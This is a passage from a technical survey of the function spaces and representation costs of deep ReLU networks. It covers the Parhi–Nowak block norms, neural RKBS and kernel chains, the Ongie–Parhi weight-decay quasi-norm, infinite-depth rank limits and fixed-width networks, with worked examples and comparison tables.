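Because the norm uses the Euclidean length of vₖ, it is smaller when outputs share neurons. Consider a block with one input and two outputs, and data at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first output should take the values 0, 0, 1, 3, as in the four-point example above, and the second the values 0, 0, 1, 1. Joining the points for the second output with straight lines gives a kink of size 1 at x = 1 and one of size −1 at x = 2. The first output can have a single kink of size 2 at x = 1.5 or two kinks of size 1 at x = 1 and x = 2. Its norm on its own is 2 either way. With the single kink, the two outputs share no neurons, and the block's norm is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. With two kinks, they use the same two neurons, with outgoing weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the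 block's norm is 2√2, or about 2.83.

The 2021 version of the theory added up the norms of the outputs, so both blocks would have a penalty of 4. Parhi and Nowak show that with this penalty there is always an optimal block in which each neuron feeds only one output. In the 2026 version they adopt the Euclidean length and credit the analysis of neuron sharing to Shenouda and colleagues. When there are many inputs, outputs that share neurons all vary in the same few directions.

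### Finite blocks as solutions

Let H be the number of blocks. Each block has one hidden layer, so the network has H hidden layers and depth L = H + 1. The problem is to minimise

Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ(|f₁|_R + … + |f_H|_R), where f(x) = f_H(…f₂(f₁(x))),

over all lists of blocks f₁, …, f_H in which block ℓ has d_ℓ outputs. The user chooses H and the dimensions between the blocks, while the data determine the number of inputs and final outputs. Nothing limits the number of neurons inside a block, which may even be infinite. Parhi and Nowak prove that if this problem has a solution, then it has one in which block ℓ is a finite network with at most

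min(N², N·d_ℓ)

neurons, where N is the number of data points. With 100 data points, a block with 10 outputs needs at most 1,000 neurons and a block with 500 outputs at most 10,000.

The proof runs the data through an optimal list of blocks, which gives N input vectors and N output vectors for each block. Each block must have the smallest seminorm among all blocks that map its inputs to its outputs, because replacing it with one with a smaller seminorm would not change any prediction on the data. Each block therefore solves a fitting problem with one hidden layer, and the earlier representer theorem applies. Fitting N vectors with d entries each imposes N·d conditions, so N·d neurons are enough.

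If d is larger than N, a projection reduces the bound to N², which does not depend on d. The N output vectors span a space of at most N dimensions. Projecting the affine term and every vₖ onto this space does not change the fit or make any vₖ longer, so the block behaves as if it had at most N outputs.

The outgoing weights V of one block and the incoming weights W of the next connect two hidden layers, with no activation function between them. Without skip connections, one can merge V and W into a single matrix WV, whose rank is at most the number of outputs between the blocks. For example, if two blocks of 1,000 neurons have a 10-dimensional vector between them, WV has a million entries but rank at most 10, and the 20,000 entries of V and W describe it.

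Parhi and Nowak see the theorem as support for two practical design choices, skip connections and low-rank weight matrices. The support is limited because the problem already includes both. The user fixes the rank by choosing the dimensions between blocks, and the skip connections come from the affine terms in each block's function space.

Training finite blocks with weight decay on V and W, but not on the skip connections, minimises the same objective. Weight decay on the merged matrices of an ordinary network is a different penalty, with a different representation cost. The training problem is non-convex, and Parhi and Nowak note that their results give no algorithm for solving it.

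### The slope of a composition

The slope of a ReLU never exceeds 1, so moving the input from x to y changes the output of a neuron by at most ‖vₖ‖‖wₖ‖‖x − y‖. Adding up the neurons bounds the slope of a block by its seminorm plus a contribution from the affine term. Parhi and Nowak therefore use a full norm ‖f‖, which adds to the seminorm the absolute values of f at the origin and of its changes from there to the unit point on each axis. They prove that the slope of a block is at most ‖f‖. In a composition, each block can stretch distances by at most its own factor, so

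‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖f₁‖ · ‖f₂‖ · … · ‖f_H‖ · ‖x − y‖.

If the full norms of H blocks sum to S, their product is at most (S/H)ᴴ, so composing three blocks with S = 6 gives a function with slope at most 8. The 2021 version therefore controls the slope by penalising S. The 2026 version does not control the slope, because it penalises only the seminorms, and the affine block 1000x has seminorm zero despite its slope of 1000.

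The sawtooth from the previous section shows how loose the bound can be. On [0, 1] the tent map equals 2x − 4(x − ½)₊. Its seminorm is 4, and its full norm is also 4 because the tent is zero at x = 0 and x = 1. Composing five tents gives a sawtooth with 32 pieces and slope 32, while the product of the norms is 4⁵ = 1,024.

The additive penalty for this sawtooth is 5 · 4 = 20, while every path norm for it on [−1, 1] is at least 1,008, however deep the network. The additive penalty grows linearly with the number of tents, although each added tent doubles the number of teeth. Depth saturation therefore does not extend to this penalty.

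### One function, many lists of blocks

Even a single ReLU neuron can be split into two blocks in many ways. All four rows below give (x)₊:

| first block | second block | sum of seminorms | sum of full norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x)₊ | z | 1 | 3 |
| x | (z)₊ | 1 | 3 |
| (x)₊ | (z)₊ | 2 | 4 |
| 0.01(x)₊ | 100z | 0.01 | 100.02 |

Both sums depend on how the function is decomposed, not on the function alone. Parhi and Nowak acknowledge that a function can have many decompositions, so they optimise over lists of blocks instead of composed functions. These lists form a Banach space whose norm is the sum of the full norms. This makes the fitting problem well defined but does not assign a size to the composed function. Parhi and Nowak say the main open question is how to describe the set of composed functions more precisely.

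The last row of the table shows a problem with the 2026 version. Suppose that the network has one output and at least two blocks, and that no affine function fits the data. Any g of finite seminorm that fits the data exactly can be represented by having the first block compute εg and an affine block multiply the result by 1/ε. The loss is then zero and the penalty is ε|g|_R, which tends to zero with ε. A solution would therefore need zero loss and zero penalty. But zero penalty requires every block to be affine, and a composition of affine blocks cannot fit the data. The problem has no solution, so the theorem, which assumes one, does not apply.

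Parhi and Nowak remark that solutions exist under mild conditions and refer to the 2021 version for the proof. That proof uses a penalty on the full norms, which also penalises the factor 1/ε. Restoring a penalty on the affine parts repairs the 2026 theorem. The width bound min(N², N·d_ℓ) still holds, because the same argument applies to the neurons of each block with the block's affine part held fixed.

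Taking the smallest sum over all decompositions of a function does not turn the additive penalty into a norm, because a norm must scale by the same factor as the function. In a ReLU network with H blocks and no biases, multiplying every block by a positive number a multiplies the output by aᴴ but the penalty only by a. With three blocks and a = 2, the function becomes 8 times as large, while the penalty only doubles.

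For example, the slope bound implies that the full norms of the blocks in any decomposition of (x)₊ sum to at least 2. If the infimum of these sums were a norm, it would be at least 200 for 100(x)₊. But composing the two blocks 7.1(x)₊ and 14.1z gives 100(x)₊ to within rounding, and their full norms sum to only 14.2 + 14.1 = 28.3.

For a fixed dimension between the blocks, the composed functions also need not form a vector space. The pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) is a composition of two blocks with a single number between them, where the first block computes 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| and the second applies a ReLU. The function x₁ is also such a composition, but the sum of the two functions is not. Outside the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1 the sum equals x₁, so the number between the blocks must determine x₁ there. By continuity, this number must be a strictly increasing or strictly decreasing function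 of the sum on the whole plane. It would therefore have a crease along the edge of the diamond that stops at the corners, which no function from a one-hidden-layer space can have. Two numbers between the blocks, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| and x₁, are enough to represent this sum.

### Multiplying the norms

For networks without biases or skip connections, Parhi and Nowak also consider multiplying the block penalties instead of adding them:

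(Σₖ ‖vₖ‖‖wₖ‖ in block 1) · … · (Σₖ ‖vₖ‖‖wₖ‖ in block H).

Multiplying every block by a factor a multiplies this product by aᴴ, which is the correct scaling. The product also bounds the path norm from above, apart from a different treatment of the first and last layers. Expanding it gives one term for each choice of one neuron per block. If a neuron has outgoing weights v and a neuron in the next block has incoming weights w, the merged weight between them is w·v, whose absolute value is at most ‖w‖‖v‖. Each term is therefore at least as large as the product of the absolute values of the merged weights along the path through those neurons.

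The product still depends on the decomposition. If the first block computes (x)₊ and the second applies another ReLU, the product is 1. Adding a second output (x − 1)₊ to the first block, to which the second block gives zero weight, raises the product to 2 without changing the function.

### Infinitely many hidden units

In *Neural Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces and Representer Theorems for Deep Networks*, Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues (2024) object to fixing the dimensions between blocks. They concede that low rank may make a network more stable, but consider the choice of rank arbitrary and attribute the restriction mainly to technical reasons. In their construction, every hidden layer is an infinite sequence of numbers whose squares have a finite sum.

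One construction represents each layer by a vector measure on the neurons of the previous layer. The mass at neuron m is the vector wₘ of all its outgoing weights, which may have infinitely many entries. The total variation of the measure is the sum of the lengths ‖wₘ‖, plus the length of the bias vector. The penalty is the sum of these total variations over all layers. The activation function must have bounded slope and be zero at zero, which ensures that each layer again produces a sequence with a finite sum of squares. An activation function that is not zero at zero can be shifted and the biases adjusted to match.

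Because the penalty includes every weight and bias, the problem with the affine terms does not arise, and Bartolucci and colleagues prove that a solution exists if the loss is continuous in the prediction. They then work backwards from the output. With p outputs and N data points, the last layer of weights needs to use at most N·p hidden neurons. The layer before it therefore has to produce only N·p numbers and can ignore the rest of the infinite sequence. Repeating the argument gives

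width of a hidden layer ≤ N · (width of the next layer).

For ten data points, one output and three hidden layers, the bounds are 1,000, 100 and 10 neurons, counted from the input, the same as in Nakhleh and Nowak's theorem for the layer-by-layer spaces. The projection argument above also applies here, because hidden vectors again have Euclidean lengths. The N vectors that a layer must produce span at most N dimensions, so N² neurons are enough in every hidden layer, which lowers the first bound from 1,000 to 100.

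Infinitely wide layers can hold two networks side by side, so the sum of two functions in this set is also in the set. However, the penalty is still a norm on lists of layers. Bartolucci and colleagues call the set a deep RKBS "with slight abuse of language", because the Banach space consists of the lists and the map from lists to functions is not linear.

### Composing kernels instead of functions

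Heeringa, Spek and Brune (2025), in *Deep Networks are Reproducing Kernel Chains*, trace the difficulty to the extra linear layer that appears when one composes shallow networks. They compose kernels instead. In the work of Spek and colleagues described earlier, a kernel φ(x, w) gives the output at input x of the neuron with parameters w. For a fixed x, it lists the outputs of all neurons in the first hidden layer. A neuron in the second hidden layer forms a weighted sum of this list, which is the value f(x) of some function f from the first space. It then adds a bias b and applies the activation function σ. The kernel for two hidden layers is therefore

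φ₂(x, (f, b)) = σ(f(x) + b) · β(f, b),

where β is a positive factor that keeps the kernel bounded. The parameters of a second-layer neuron are now a function and a bias. Integrating φ₂ against signed measures on the pairs (f, b) gives the functions of the new space, and the least total variation gives the norm. Further layers follow in the same way.

Functions depend linearly on the measure at every step, so each space in the chain is a Banach space. For the ReLU with β(f, b) = 1/(‖f‖ + |b|), Heeringa and colleagues prove that the spaces and norms are the same as those of E and Wojtowytsch. They add a dual space and a reproducing kernel at every depth, and a version for other activation functions.

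| | composed Radon spaces | neural RKBS | kernel chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| activation function | ReLU | bounded slope | any for which β keeps the kernel bounded |
| between hidden layers | vector of fixed dimension | no limit on the rank | no limit on the rank |
| penalty applies to | list of blocks | list of layers | function |
| neurons in a hidden layer, N data points | min(N², N·d_ℓ) | N times the width of the next layer | N, for matching values |

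The last entry in the table follows from linear algebra. The values of a function at N data points form a vector with N entries, so linear combinations of N suitably chosen neurons in the last hidden layer can produce the values of every function in the space. The inputs to these neurons are also functions on the N data points, so N neurons in the previous layer can produce them all in the same way. Every function in the space therefore agrees on the data with a network that has at most N neurons per hidden layer, and only the output weights depend on the function.

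In the January 2025 version of the paper, Heeringa and colleagues also state that the output weights of this network give the function's norm on the data, and conclude that fitting problems have optimal solutions of this width. The equality of norms fails even for one hidden layer and the inputs −1, 0 and 1. With the ReLU and the same β, the neurons 1, (x)₊, (−x)₊ and ½(x + 1)₊ all have norm 1 on these inputs, and no other combination of neurons produces any of them with a total absolute output weight of 1 or less. A network with three fixed neurons can therefore give the correct norm for at most three of these four functions. N neurons per layer are enough to match the values of an optimal function, but matching them may require a larger norm.

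## What weight decay measures in deep networks

The norms in the last two sections come from penalties chosen to suit the theory. In practice the usual penalty is weight decay, which leads to the variation norm for L = 2. In February 2026, Parhi asked whether the native space for L > 2 is a linear space, meaning that it contains all sums and multiples of its members. In June, Ongie and Parhi proved that it is linear and complete. Its measure of size is a quasi-norm, and is not a norm when there are at least two inputs and two outputs.

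They study plain fully connected ReLU networks with d inputs, D outputs and hidden layers of any width. If W₁, …, W_L are the weight matrices, the penalty is

C(θ) = (‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²)/L,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. Biases carry no penalty. R_L denotes the resulting representation cost, with limits included.

### Deep linear networks

Without activation functions, a network computes x ↦ Ax with A = W_L⋯W₁. Extra layers then add no new functions, but they change what each function costs. The cost depends on the singular values of A. A matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank. A standard result on matrix factorisation gives the cost as

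R_L(A) = σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …

A network attains this value if its layers share the stretching equally. Take L = 4 and the matrix diag(16, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 16 and leaves the second unchanged. If all four layers are diag(2, 1), the squared weights in each layer sum to 5, so the average over layers is 5, which equals 16^(1/2) + 1. If one layer were diag(16, 1) and the other three were the identity, the average would be 65.75.

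For L = 2 the cost is the sum of the singular values, which is a norm. For larger L it is not convex. The matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) each cost 1 at every depth, but their midpoint diag(½, ½) costs 2 · (½)^(2/L):

| L | diag(1, 0) or diag(0, 1) | midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.74 |
| L → ∞ | 1 | 2 |

The set of matrices with cost at most 1 is not convex, because the midpoint of two such matrices can have a cost above 1. As the depth L grows, the contribution of each nonzero singular value to the cost tends to 1, so the cost tends to the rank. Weight decay on a very deep linear network therefore nearly penalises the rank.

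The architecture matters too, even when it does not change which functions the network can compute. If every layer but the last is diagonal, so that it only rescales each coordinate, the minimum sum of squared weights needed to represent w·x is proportional to Σᵢ|wᵢ|^(2/L), which favours weight vectors with few nonzero entries. Convolutional layers similarly favour weight vectors with few nonzero Fourier coefficients. In a fully connected linear network with one output, A has a single row and a single singular value, ‖w‖. Raising the minimum to the power L/2 then gives a quantity proportional to ‖w‖, which is convex, so the lack of convexity appears only when such networks have at least two outputs.

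### Adding and scaling ReLU networks

Two short constructions show that the native space of ReLU networks is linear. The first is familiar from the path norm: placing networks for f and g side by side gives a network for f + g. Its sum of squared weights is the total of the two sums, so

R_L(f + g) ≤ R_L(f) + R_L(g).

To multiply f by a number c, multiply every weight matrix by |c|^(1/L), adjust the biases to match, and change the sign of the last layer if c is negative. The L factors combine to |c| at the output, while each squared weight grows by |c|^(2/L):

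R_L(cf) = |c|^(2/L) R_L(f).

Both relations carry over to limits of networks, so sums and multiples of functions with finite representation cost also have finite representation cost. The first construction again needs unlimited width.

The cost satisfies the triangle inequality but does not scale like a norm. At depth 4, multiplying a function by 16 multiplies its cost by only 4. The power

q(f) = R_L(f)^(L/2)

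scales correctly, but it loses the triangle inequality. Ongie and Parhi's relation becomes q(f + g)^(2/L) ≤ q(f)^(2/L) + q(g)^(2/L), from which one can deduce only

q(f + g) ≤ 2^(L/2 − 1) (q(f) + q(g)).

The constant is 1 for L = 2, 2 for L = 4 and 16 for L = 10. At depth 4, the inequality is the same as the one for the quasi-norm (√|a| + √|b|)² on the plane in the background section.

The quantity q(f) also bounds the slope of f. Layer ℓ stretches distances by at most a factor of ‖W_ℓ‖, so the slope of a network is at most the product of the norms ‖W_ℓ‖. This product is at most C(θ)^(L/2) by the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. Hence only constant functions have q(f) = 0. Ongie and Parhi obtain a full quasi-norm by taking the larger of q(f) and the length of f(e) for a fixed input e.

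Completeness follows from the same slope bound. If the functions in a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another in the quasi-norm, the slopes of their differences tend to zero, so the sequence converges to some function. Because the definition of R_L includes limits, R_L is finite for this function, and the sequence also converges to it in the quasi-norm.

### Two functions and their midpoint

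These inequalities do not yet exclude the possibility that q is a norm, since the constant 2^(L/2 − 1) might be unnecessarily large. To show that it is not, Ongie and Parhi use the Jacobian Df(x), the matrix of partial derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. For a finite network, at almost every x,

Df(x) = W_L P_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ P₁ W₁,

where each P is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on at x and a 0 for every neuron that is off.

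The product of the two largest singular values of a matrix, σ₁σ₂, is the largest factor by which the matrix can enlarge an area. For a product of matrices, this factor is at most the product of the individual factors. The matrices P never enlarge an area, and W_ℓ enlarges it by at most

σ₁σ₂ ≤ (σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 ≤ ‖W_ℓ‖²/2.

Multiplying over the layers and using the inequality of means again gives

σ₁σ₂ of Df(x) ≤ (R_L(f)/2)^L.

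Proving the bound for limits of networks takes an extra step, because the Jacobians of a convergent sequence of functions can oscillate without converging at any point. But the averages of their 2 × 2 determinants over a region do converge, which is enough for the bound to hold in the limit.

Now take two functions on a disc of radius 2 around the origin:

f₁(x) = ((x₁ + 1)₊, 0) and f₂(x) = (0, (x₂ + 1)₊).

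A chain with one neuron per hidden layer and all weights equal to 1 computes each of f₁ and f₂ with R_L = 1, and the slope bound rules out a smaller value. Near the origin both neurons are active, so the midpoint h = (f₁ + f₂)/2 has Jacobian diag(½, ½). The area bound then gives ¼ ≤ (R_L(h)/2)^L, or R_L(h) ≥ 2^(1 − 2/L). Adding the two chains and scaling their weights gives a matching upper bound, so R_L(h) = 2^(1 − 2/L).

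The costs therefore equal those in the table for linear networks. Measured by q, two functions of size 1 have a midpoint of size 2 at depth 4 and size 16 at depth 10, so the constant in the quasi-norm inequality is the best possible. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Pro found the first proof of this nonconvexity, and Ongie and Parhi rewrote it with the help of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The theorem requires L > 2, at least two inputs, at least two outputs and a region with nonempty interior. With only one input or one output, the Jacobian has at most one nonzero singular value, and the area bound gives no information.

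The theorem also does not rule out a true norm that agrees with the quasi-norm up to constant factors. Such a norm exists only if averages of functions of size 1 stay below some fixed size, however many are averaged. Extending the example to k functions, each with its own input and output, gives an average of size k^(L/2 − 1). But k cannot exceed the number of inputs or outputs, so these averages stay bounded for a given architecture. Ongie and Parhi list the existence of an equivalent norm as an open problem.

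### Hidden layers of width N²

Ongie and Parhi prove that the fitting problem has a finite-width solution here too. For N data points and any continuous loss that grows without bound as the predictions do, some minimiser of loss plus λR_L(f) is a depth-L network with at most N² neurons in each hidden layer. If every hidden layer has at least N² neurons, every global minimum of the ordinary training problem with weight decay also gives a function that minimises loss plus λR_L(f).

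The proof removes surplus neurons one layer at a time. As with one hidden layer, balancing a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights v reduces its share of the squared weights to 2‖w‖‖v‖. On the data, the layer passes N vectors to the next. The theorem of Shenouda and colleagues that gave the N² bound for blocks shows that N² of the neurons can produce the same vectors without increasing the sum of ‖w‖‖v‖. After rebalancing, the predictions on the data are the same and the penalty is no larger.

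Proving that a minimiser exists takes a separate argument, because the biases are not penalised and could grow without bound. If a neuron is active at every data point, Ongie and Parhi lower its bias until its output is zero at one of them, then adjust the next layer's biases to compensate. This keeps all neuron outputs bounded. Every weight matrix is penalised, so unpenalised affine blocks cannot drive the penalty to zero as they could in the previous section.

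For ten data points and L = 4, the bound is 100 neurons in each hidden layer, compared with up to 1,000 for the layer-by-layer norm. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, it is 3.6 billion neurons per layer, so the theorem does not directly cover networks of practical width. The bound may be far from sharp. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, cites an earlier bound of N(N + 1) for finite networks and reports that much smaller widths can be enough in experiments.

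### The path norm and the squared weights

Weight decay and the path norm are both penalties on plain networks, and Nakhleh and Nowak compare them directly. For a ReLU network of depth L with one output that computes f,

depth-L norm of f ≤ path norm ≤ (sum of squared weights / L)^(L/2).

In their version, the sum includes the squared first-layer biases, and later layers have no separate biases. The second inequality follows from writing the path norm as a product of matrices whose entries are the absolute values of the weights. This product is at most the product of the lengths ‖W_ℓ‖, which the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means bounds in terms of the sum of squares. The power L/2 is needed because scaling every layer by t > 1 multiplies the path norm by t^L but the sum of squares by only t².

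In the depth-3 example from the section on layer-by-layer spaces, the network's path norm was 23, but the function's norm is at most 13.5 because another network represents the same function with a smaller path norm. The squared weights of the original network, including the first-layer biases, sum to 37.25, which gives (37.25/3)^1.5 ≈ 43.8. Rescaling the layers until all three have the same sum of squares lowers this value to 26.6 without changing the path norm.

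After rescaling, the weight-decay bound still depends on whether paths through the network stay separate or merge. Suppose a network of depth 4 computes |x| = (x)₊ + (−x)₊. It can carry the two terms separately through all three hidden layers and add them at the end, or add them immediately after the first hidden layer and carry only the sum. The path norm is 2 either way, but the weight-decay bound, with the best scaling, is 4 for separate channels and 2 for a single channel. Weight decay, unlike the path norm, therefore favours networks that merge their channels early. At depth L, the bound for n equal channels is n^(L/2) if they stay separate and n if they merge immediately after the first hidden layer.

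A small weight-decay cost implies a small path norm, so the limits on oscillation from the layer-by-layer theory also apply to networks with weight decay. The converse does not follow from the inequality. The penalties from the last three sections compare as follows:

| penalty | network | measure of size | hidden width for N data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| path norm (Nakhleh and Nowak) | plain | norm on functions | N^(L−ℓ) in layer ℓ |
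| sum over blocks (Parhi and Nowak) | extra linear layer between blocks | norm on lists of blocks | min(N², N·d_ℓ) |
| sum over layers (Bartolucci and colleagues) | infinitely many hidden units allowed | norm on lists of layers | N times the width of the next layer |
| weight decay (Ongie and Parhi) | plain | quasi-norm on functions | N² |

Chen's neural Hilbert ladders, another deep construction with a quasi-norm, are unions of kernel spaces built from hierarchies of kernels. Ongie and Parhi note that nobody has determined how the ladders relate to the native spaces of weight decay.

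### How the spaces grow with depth

Every function in the native space at depth L is also in the one at depth L + 1. An additional hidden layer can pass on a number t as (t)₊ − (−t)₊, and Ongie and Parhi calculate the resulting cost:

R_(L+1)(f) ≤ (2L · R_L(f) + 2D)/(L + 1).

Going from L = 2 to L = 3 adds new functions if there are at least two inputs. The proof uses the pyramid and applies to functions with one output on all of ℝᵈ.

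For larger L, the functions that finite networks compute need separate treatment from the limits. Finite ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous functions with finitely many linear pieces, provided they are deep enough. The classical bound on the necessary depth grows like log₂ d, where d is the number of inputs. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) explains that the problem reduces to computing maxima of d + 1 affine functions, because every piecewise linear function of d inputs is a combination of such maxima. According to Ongie and Parhi, that paper's bound showed that L = 3 is enough for up to 11 inputs. In August, *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (2026) stated that no function was known to need more than two hidden layers. In October, *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) proved that a network with two hidden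 layers can compute every function that a ReLU network of any depth can.

This answers one of Ongie and Parhi's open questions. They asked whether a piecewise linear function of finite cost at depth L is always a finite network of that depth, as McCarty had proved for L = 2. The answer is yes for L ≥ 3, because every piecewise linear function is a finite network of depth 3. The native spaces may still grow beyond depth 3, because rewriting a deeper network as one of depth 3 may require much larger weights. A sequence of depth-4 networks could have bounded cost while the cost of the equivalent depth-3 networks grows without limit, and the limit function might then belong to the depth-4 space but not the depth-3 space. It remains open whether this happens for functions of two or more inputs.

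With one input, the spaces do not grow at all, as one can deduce from Nakhleh and Nowak's saturation argument. Their argument tracks the total change in slope plus a contribution from the two ends of the interval. If one counts only the slopes at the ends, adding a bias has no effect, so the argument also covers free biases in every layer. Applying a ReLU does not increase the total, and for an affine function wx + b it is 2|w|. Therefore, for one output and any depth,

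∫|f″| ≤ 2 · (path norm without biases) ≤ 2 · R_L(f)^(L/2).

On an interval, the native space at depth 2 is exactly the set of functions with finite ∫|f″|, so the native spaces at all depths coincide. The quasi-norm agrees with the depth-2 norm up to constants that depend on L, so it is equivalent to a norm.

The inequality also holds along any straight line when there are more inputs, because restricting a network to a line of unit direction does not increase its weights. It follows that the native spaces do not contain every function of bounded slope, however deep the network, which settles another of Ongie and Parhi's questions. For example, the function x₁² sin(1/x₁), set to zero at x₁ = 0, has slope at most 3 for |x₁| ≤ 1. Near zero its slope oscillates between about −1 and 1 infinitely often, so its total change in slope is infinite. It is therefore outside the native space at every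 depth, on any region with the origin in its interior.

### The limit of infinite depth

For linear networks, the cost tends to the rank as L grows. Jacot looked for a counterpart for ReLU networks and proposed two definitions of rank for a piecewise linear function. The Jacobian rank is the largest rank that Df(x) has at any point where it exists. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which f is a composition of two piecewise linear functions with only k numbers passed between them. For a linear function both equal the ordinary rank. Jacot proves that on a bounded region

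Jacobian rank ≤ lim R_L(f) ≤ bottleneck rank as L → ∞.

Jacot's cost also includes the biases, but Ongie and Parhi state that the bounds hold with or without them.

The upper bound comes from a network that is wide only at its ends. Suppose that f passes through a bottleneck of two numbers, and that the layers on either side of it, ten in all, have squared weights totalling 60. The remaining L − 10 layers only pass the two numbers on, and the squared weights in each sum to 2. The average per layer is then 4 for L = 20, 2.4 for L = 100 and 2.04 for L = 1,000. For the lower bound, Jacot proves that the cost is at least Σₖσₖ^(2/L), where the σₖ are the singular values of Df(x). As L grows, this sum approaches the number of nonzero singular values.

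The Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank can differ. Suppose f limits each of two coordinates to the range from −1 to 1, so that 1.5 becomes 1 and −2 becomes −1, and its domain is the region between the squares with side lengths 2 and 4 centred at the origin. At every point of this region, at least one coordinate is outside the range or at its edge, so f maps the region onto the boundary of the inner square. This boundary is one-dimensional, so the Jacobian rank is 1. The bottleneck rank is 2, because any continuous function that assigns a number to each point of a closed loop gives two points the same number. By Jacot's theorem, the limiting cost is between 1 and 2. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank, which would make it 2 here, but has not proved even that the limit is always a whole number.

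With a single output, both ranks are 1 for every nonconstant piecewise linear function, so the limiting cost is the same for one ReLU neuron and for a sawtooth with a thousand teeth. Their costs differ only in terms that vanish as L grows, and the power L/2 in the quasi-norm magnifies these differences again.

Adding linear layers has a different effect from adding ReLU layers. Parhi's lectures describe a result by Parkinson and colleagues on networks with many linear layers followed by one ReLU layer and a single output. As the number of linear layers grows, the weight-decay penalty tends to the index rank, the number of independent input directions in which the function varies. For (x₁)₊ + (x₂)₊ the index rank is 2, while the bottleneck rank is 1. The linear layers must preserve both coordinates for the ReLU layer, but a deep ReLU network can compute the sum early and pass on one number.

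A bias towards low rank can also go too far. Any finite training set has an exact fit of bottleneck rank 1. One can project the inputs onto a line on which no two of them coincide, and then map the points on this line to the required outputs. Jacot concludes that at a global minimum the cost is at most 1 + C_N/L, where C_N depends on the training data. The second singular value of the Jacobian is then at most

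((1 + C_N/L)/2)^(L/2),

which shrinks exponentially once L is much larger than C_N. If the true function has rank 2, a sufficiently deep network will therefore underestimate it. Linear networks rarely have this problem, because matrices of rank 1 cannot fit arbitrary data.

With more data, the effect appears only at greater depth. Jacot shows that if the true function has rank k > 1, C_N grows without bound as N increases, but the constant C in a second upper bound, k + C/L, does not depend on N. For k = 2, the rank-1 bound is lower only when L exceeds C_N − C. This suggests that minimisers have the correct rank over some range of depths, but comparing two upper bounds does not prove it. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) reports that much of the literature observes approximately low-rank weights and activations in deep networks trained with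 gradient methods. Jacot's results concern global minima and do not establish whether training reaches them.

As evidence for the conjecture, Jacot proves that every global minimum has a layer whose outputs on the data are nearly of rank 1. The ratio of their second singular value to their first is of order L^(−1/4). This ratio shrinks slowly with depth. Ignoring constants, it takes 10,000 layers to reach 0.1.

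Jacot's theorem applies to functions that finite networks compute exactly. Ongie and Parhi extend the lower bound to the whole native space by using the product of the k largest singular values in place of σ₁σ₂. For functions that are only limits of networks, they leave open whether the bottleneck rank still gives an upper bound and whether the representation cost converges as depth increases.

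## Networks with fixed layer widths

All the linear spaces described so far depend on unlimited width, because the sum of two networks of width K generally needs width 2K. Practical networks have fixed widths, and the functions they compute do not form a vector space. A Banach space can still be built from fixed-width networks by including their sums, but the widths then have little effect on which functions the space contains.

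### Sums and averages

A network with one input and one hidden neuron computes a function of the form v(wx + b)₊ + c, which either never falls or never rises. Both (x)₊ and (−x)₊ have this form, but their sum |x| first falls and then rises, so no network of width one computes it.

The same is true of their midpoint |x|/2, and every network of width one differs from it by at least ¼ somewhere on [−1, 1]. Suppose that a nondecreasing function f stays within e of |x|/2 on this interval. Then ½ − e ≤ f(−1) ≤ f(0) ≤ e, so e is at least ¼. The argument for nonincreasing functions is the same, with f(1) in place of f(−1). The constant function ¼ attains this distance.

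The gap is larger for larger functions. The functions 1000(x)₊ and 1000(−x)₊ also need only one neuron each, but their midpoint is at least 250 away from every network of width one. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender prove in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) that, for any fixed network size and nearly all activation functions, the average of two networks can be arbitrarily far from every network of that size.

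Fixing the width also prevents the representation cost from being a norm, or even a quasi-norm. At width one, if the cost is the smallest value of |v||w|, then (x)₊ and (−x)₊ both have cost 1, but their sum |x| has infinite cost. The triangle inequality therefore fails even with a constant factor.

### Limits and distant weights

Fixed-width networks can also converge to functions outside their set. Consider the width-two networks

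f_k(x) = k[(x + 1/k)₊ − (x)₊].

They are zero up to x = −1/k, rise with slope k and stay at 1 from x = 0 onwards. As k grows, they approach a step from 0 to 1, which no ReLU network computes because ReLU networks are continuous. On [−1, 1] the L² distance to the step is 1/√(3k):

| k | L² distance to the step | incoming and outgoing weights, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.577 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.183 | 3.2 |
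| 100 | 0.058 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 100 |

No network of width two therefore minimises the squared error for the step function on [−1, 1]. The error can come arbitrarily close to zero, but only if the weights grow without bound.

The convergence is not uniform, because f_k is close to 1 just to the left of zero, where the step is 0. According to Petersen and colleagues, the set of fixed-size networks is not closed in L² for any activation function used in practice. Among these functions, only the ReLU and its leaky variants make the set closed under uniform limits, and the proof covers networks with one hidden layer. The set is not closed under uniform limits for a smooth activation function σ, because k[σ(x + 1/k) − σ(x)] converges uniformly to the derivative σ′. For the logistic sigmoid, σ′ is bell-shaped, and no finite sum of sigmoids equals it.

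The missing limits of fixed-width networks matter less when the data are finite. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, the possible predictions on N data points form a finite union of polyhedral cones. This set is closed, so a best fit in squared error exists at every width. Weight decay that includes the biases also ensures that a minimum exists for a continuous loss, because it limits the search to bounded weights and biases. However, weight decay does not make the set of functions convex.

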